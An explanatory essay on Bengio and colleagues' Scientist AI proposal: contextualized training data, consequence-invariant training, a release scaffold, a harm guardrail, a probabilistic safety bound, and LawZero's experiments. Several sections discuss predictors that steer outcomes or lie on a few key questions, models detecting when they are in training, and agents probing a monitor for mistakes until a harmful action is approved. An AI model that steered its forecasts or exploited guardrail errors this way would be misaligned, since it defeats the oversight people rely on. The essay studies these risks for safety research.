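A language model trained to continue human text learns facts, but it also learns how people persuade, deceive and protect themselves. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent the model from imitating this behavior by changing its training data, a step they call contextualization. Measurements, computed results and proven statements go into the data as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. "The bank is insolvent" becomes "The Evening Post reported on 3 March that the bank is insolvent", which is true even if the bank is sound.

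The predictor then has to explain why the newspaper printed the story, and its training always includes the truth of the claim among the possible explanations. Suppose 2% of similar banks are insolvent, and the paper would print such a story about 60% of insolvent banks and 3% of sound ones. The chance that this bank is insolvent is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.03} \approx 0.29.$$

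If ten other papers copy the story without checking it, the chance stays at 0.29. A model that imitates text would become more likely to call the bank insolvent, because eleven papers now do. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. The predictor would learn about the people making the claims, but the probability it gives to a flat Earth would not necessarily change.

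Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished method. They assume that facts about the world will usually be the best explanations, because a single fact can account for many separate reports. That seems likely for a bank's cash reserves, which somebody eventually counts, but less certain for people's intentions, where nearly all the evidence is what people say.

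### The target of training

The predictor, written Q, receives a statement y and a context x, and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training moves this towards

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where D_n is the set of n training records. P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before the system has seen any data, which favours causal explanations with short descriptions. P_n is the Bayesian posterior, the result of using Bayes' rule to give more weight to the explanations that best fit the data.

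Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so a neural network approximates it. Another component, the Explainer, can help by suggesting intermediate statements, such as "the bank's largest lender has withdrawn". The predictor estimates the probability of each one and combines these estimates. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates whatever it suggests.

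Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model used, and not on the effects those answers might have, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

### What the training may not use

Bengio and colleagues apply consequence-invariant training to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among its saved versions (checkpoints). None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor based on the real, predicted or desired effects of its answers.

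This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and training on whether users liked an answer. It also rules out some ordinary engineering practices, such as trying several checkpoints in public use and keeping the one with the smallest error. Selecting a checkpoint this way, like choosing among training set-ups, can favour a predictor that steers the outcome.

The predictor may still learn about consequences. Developers can ask it what a forecast would do to the bank. They can also record what happens after they release a forecast and add that record to the data for a later training run. But they can't use the record to decide which current predictor to keep.

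In a spring 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier researchers had thought an oracle could be trained to make good predictions only by reinforcement learning. Such an oracle might lie now to obtain more computing power, or to make the world simpler and easier to predict. This is a fair criticism of a forecaster rewarded for its public record, but not of the counterfactual oracle, which used erasure to keep its predictions' effects on the world from influencing its reward.

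### A test based on swapping futures

A ban on certain signals might miss indirect ones, so Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. They consider every way of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities. If σ is such a rearrangement, a consequence-invariant predictor satisfies

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

In their example, a number goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the announced forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor with the goal of moving the number to 5 could announce 0.75 whenever the number was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above, and checking the forecasts would reveal no errors.

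The definition forbids this. The prior treats up and down alike, so swapping them is a permitted rearrangement. A predictor that outputs 0.75 at −3 must therefore output 0.25 at 3, whereas one steering toward 5 would output 0.75 at both.

But a predictor heading for zero passes, because it already outputs 0.75 below zero and 0.25 above. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse. A bank's failure isn't a mirror image of its survival, so it is unclear how much steering the definition would forbid in that case.

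They prove that the exact posterior satisfies the definition. A half-trained predictor almost certainly won't satisfy it, because its errors will be lopsided, so they require only that each training update treat rearranged futures alike. They admit this requirement is strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour.

### One answer for each possible release

If readers react to a forecast, a question such as "How likely is a bank run?" may have several correct answers or none. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the release of a prediction as an intervention, meaning an action on the world. The predictor must instead answer questions such as "How likely is a bank run if the newspaper prints 0.6?" The posterior gives a single answer for each number the newspaper might print.

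The predictor's answer for a printed forecast q is again the reaction function f(q). Printing a number can change the future but is not evidence about the bank's existing accounts, so the predictor must not revise its view of the past because of it. During training, no error signal may travel back through an imagined release to the released forecast. Blocking this signal removes the term that rewarded steering from the earlier formula for the slope of a public forecaster's error.

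A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a number that would still be right after its release:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, do(\text{release } q)\big).$$

In the bank example, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct, the scaffold finds all three and chooses by written criteria that people can audit. One permitted criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm, here 0.1. Heitzig notes that the problem of multiple answers has moved from the predictor to the scaffold, where the set-valued rule could serve as one of the criteria. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the answer that commits the least about the future.

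If no forecast would be correct, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but that isn't always best for the people affected. In the earlier example, a central bank's software lends emergency cash after any forecast above 0.3, which cuts the chance of a run from 0.4 to 0.1. The closest forecast is 0.3, which is off by 0.1 and leaves the bank without the cash. A forecast of 0.31 is off by 0.21 but gets the bank the cash. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the scaffold should put accuracy or safety first.

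Elections are harder still. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio imagined an AI so trusted that whichever candidate it named would win. A scaffold that picked the less harmful forecast would be choosing the government. Written criteria would at least make the basis for that choice visible. The scaffold could also refuse to answer, but then readers would get no forecast.

The method also needs good estimates of f(q) for forecasts that nobody has released. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. That might teach the predictor that forecasts can have such effects, but it would still have to work out how real depositors behave.

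### Releasing or withholding an answer

Before the scaffold releases a forecast, it uses the same predictor as a guardrail. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language. The predictor estimates the chance of H if the scaffold releases q and if it releases nothing, and the scaffold compares the two:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid do(\text{release } q)) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid do(\text{release nothing})).$$

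The logit of a probability r is log(r/(1 − r)), the logarithm of its odds. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer.

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that giving this answer would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7.

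The rule assumes that silence is the safe option. That assumption is sensible for toxins, but a regulator who gets no warning of a bank run may be worse off. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose α is 0.1 and the scaffold releases 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.09. If the increases are additive, they total 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of nearly 1%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the exact posterior, used with this guardrail, would be safe over a whole deployment. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

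### The safety bound

Training starts from a random network and involves further chance along the way, so it could end with many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. They measure this increase by the posterior's own estimate. Their theorem is that, at every step t of training,

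$$P_t(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The two factors are defined over narrow bands of predictors with similar training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band for random, untrained networks. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

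If, in each band, at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, then at most one in a million in each band is dangerous after training. The same bound therefore holds for any mixture of bands, which essentially completes the proof.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how large the factors are. If training made dangerous predictors a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, and Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove that both factors are small. They also say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

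A simpler result, which doesn't depend on C_bad, is that the system becomes safe in the limit if the predictor approaches the posterior with enough computing power and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The bound is meant to cover the predictors that training produces before reaching that limit.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users. To allow this, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

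They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the outcome is so rare in the illustration almost entirely because the mistakes are treated as independent. A network that has learned to treat friendly messages as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, the fraction would be at least 1%.

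A more careful version of the argument treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question it might answer. Suppose there are a million dimensions, 1% of them matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous only if at least 2% of its total squared error lies in that 1%. If errors point in random directions, the fraction of dangerous predictors is below about 10^−850.

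Real networks don't spread their errors evenly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie in directions that barely affect the training loss. Errors on rare questions with catastrophic stakes could easily be of this kind, so Bengio and colleagues require training to give such questions substantial weight.

Another difficulty is that almost all random networks are terrible predictors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a random network couldn't do except by incredible luck. But a trained network should be compared with the tiny fraction of random networks that happen to predict as well as it does. Those networks would also be highly capable, and nobody could find enough of them by random sampling to see how many are dangerous.

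### Can training favour them by accident?

For C_bad, the argument is that consequence-invariant training provides no signal that points towards harm. Dangerous predictors could become more common only if they happened to share a feature that training does respond to, such as how large an adjustment each error causes. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether such features predict danger among predictors with the same loss.

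If training finds systems with long-term goals more easily, as Hubinger suggested earlier, that would be an accident of this kind. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with a hidden goal would still have to make coordinated errors to achieve it, and each error would raise its loss. Training should therefore remove frequent lies. The argument is weaker for a predictor that lies only on a few important questions, because a few errors among millions of answers barely change the average loss.

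They also propose looking for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

### Harms the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers harm that comes from hidden goals in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude:

- misuse by people, including people who build the prior or choose the data to steer the result;
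- honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, and dangers that the posterior itself fails to recognise;
- attacks that use specially designed questions to fool the predictor;
- agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors affecting one another.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

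These exclusions matter a great deal for an oracle with many readers. The theorem covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, but a single modest error in a public forecast can start a bank run. A stricter guardrail might prevent this, but it would also withhold more forecasts.

To reduce misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could accept only factual questions and refuse to predict what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. A second copy of the system could filter out other dangerous questions.

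### Hidden knowledge and missing data

A model may have learned something that its answers don't reveal, and researchers call the problem of getting this information out "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI uses the same language for recorded claims and for hypotheses about the world, so people can ask whether a bank is solvent instead of what a banker would say. Training also has to make the Explainer's statements contribute to the predictions, which makes it harder for the system to attach a plausible but irrelevant explanation to an answer.

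According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the hoped-for result is a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still hold beliefs that no sentence expresses. They argue that the theorem doesn't need a full solution to this problem, because a predictor that used such beliefs to cause harm would still make the coordinated errors that they expect to be rare.

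Missing data causes a different problem. No record contains the correct probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so nobody can check the predictor's answer. Bengio and colleagues instead propose training the predictor to remove inconsistencies between its answers, and having the scaffold withhold answers when uncertainty is high. Consistency is useful evidence, but consistent answers can still be badly wrong. The researchers' accuracy results apply only with enough data and computing power, and how much is enough remains open.

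Dai and Christiano worried that BoMAI's most probable world-model might contain intelligent beings with plans of their own, and the same worry applies here. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without becoming one, and that it would then assign a higher probability to harm, making the guardrail more cautious. This works if the posterior captures the agent's plan. But if the plan includes a false estimate of the harm, the theorem can't be used to detect the problem, because it measures harm by that same posterior.

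### Independent criticism

Most of the independent criticism concerns the 2025 version, which was meant to have no awareness of its own situation. Raymond D doubted this, because a powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself. Something equivalent to persistent goals could then arise wherever its model of the world was wrong, even if it had no hidden goals and made no inaccurate predictions. The 2026 design drops part of the original aim, because its predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. The safety argument now depends on the predictor not using that knowledge to choose its answers.

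*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the old point that an answer can be dangerous even if the system has no goals. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might recommend building an agent to do it. The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers, but it can do so only if the designers' description of harm covers what the agent would later do.

The same post argues that a passive system can't learn what causes what, because correlations alone don't determine the direction of cause and effect. A commenter replied that assumptions can help, for example that causes usually come before effects. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Those records include plenty of experiments, which answers the theoretical objection. But the predictor may still learn more slowly than a system that can choose its own experiments.

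Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports in his summary that critics fear the design will arrive too late to matter. He also mentions the cost of matching the leading models. The theorem applies only to a predictor trained from scratch, and Bengio expects training one to cost about as much as training a current model of the same size, which is far more than LawZero can afford.

### Experiments so far

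LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than about ten billion adjustable numbers, from scratch. It also plans to retrain existing language models with the new data and objective. Retraining is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, because the model doesn't start from a random network. Bengio hopes to show that deception falls without any loss of ability. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

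In November 2026, the experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* list tested ordinary language models, not a trained Scientist AI. While models with 8 to 32 billion parameters read a sentence, the researchers either switched off parts of their internal activity, as developers sometimes do in training, or added random noise to it. The models could easily tell which sentence had been affected, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

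The researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to recognise that it is in training. This ability would be a problem for any design that relies on a system behaving the same way in training and in use, including this one. The results don't show whether a network trained like Scientist AI would be honest, or whether R_shell and C_bad are small.

### A guardrail for other machines

LawZero intends to use the predictor first to monitor other AI systems. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance that it will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio expects this to be useful before the rest of the design is ready because it needs no new kind of prediction.

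However, the predictor's output then goes straight to a machine, as it did with the central bank's lending software. Software that allows any bank transfer with an estimated risk below 1% will send the money if the estimate changes from 2% to 0.5%. Predictions can now affect the world without a person reading them, so the limits that readers' behaviour placed on the predictor's influence no longer apply.

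The agent may also search for the predictor's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000, an agent that can try 50,000 independent versions has a better than 99% chance of getting one through. Dangerous errors were supposed to be rare because they would require coordination, but the agent's search can supply that coordination even if the predictor has no hidden goal. A predictor would also have no goals if it gave each harm a fixed probability, regardless of what the agent did. But a guardrail that used it and blocked actions only for increasing risk would approve everything.

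Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest of this kind is hopeless, because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. That isn't possible when the guardrail monitors an agent that another company has already trained. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding the predictor with partly independent checks and operational controls, which would help if they didn't make the same mistakes as the predictor.

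LawZero's next step is to build an agent from the predictor. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then carry out the best one. Bengio says similar mathematics can provide guarantees for such an agent, but the published theorem doesn't cover it.
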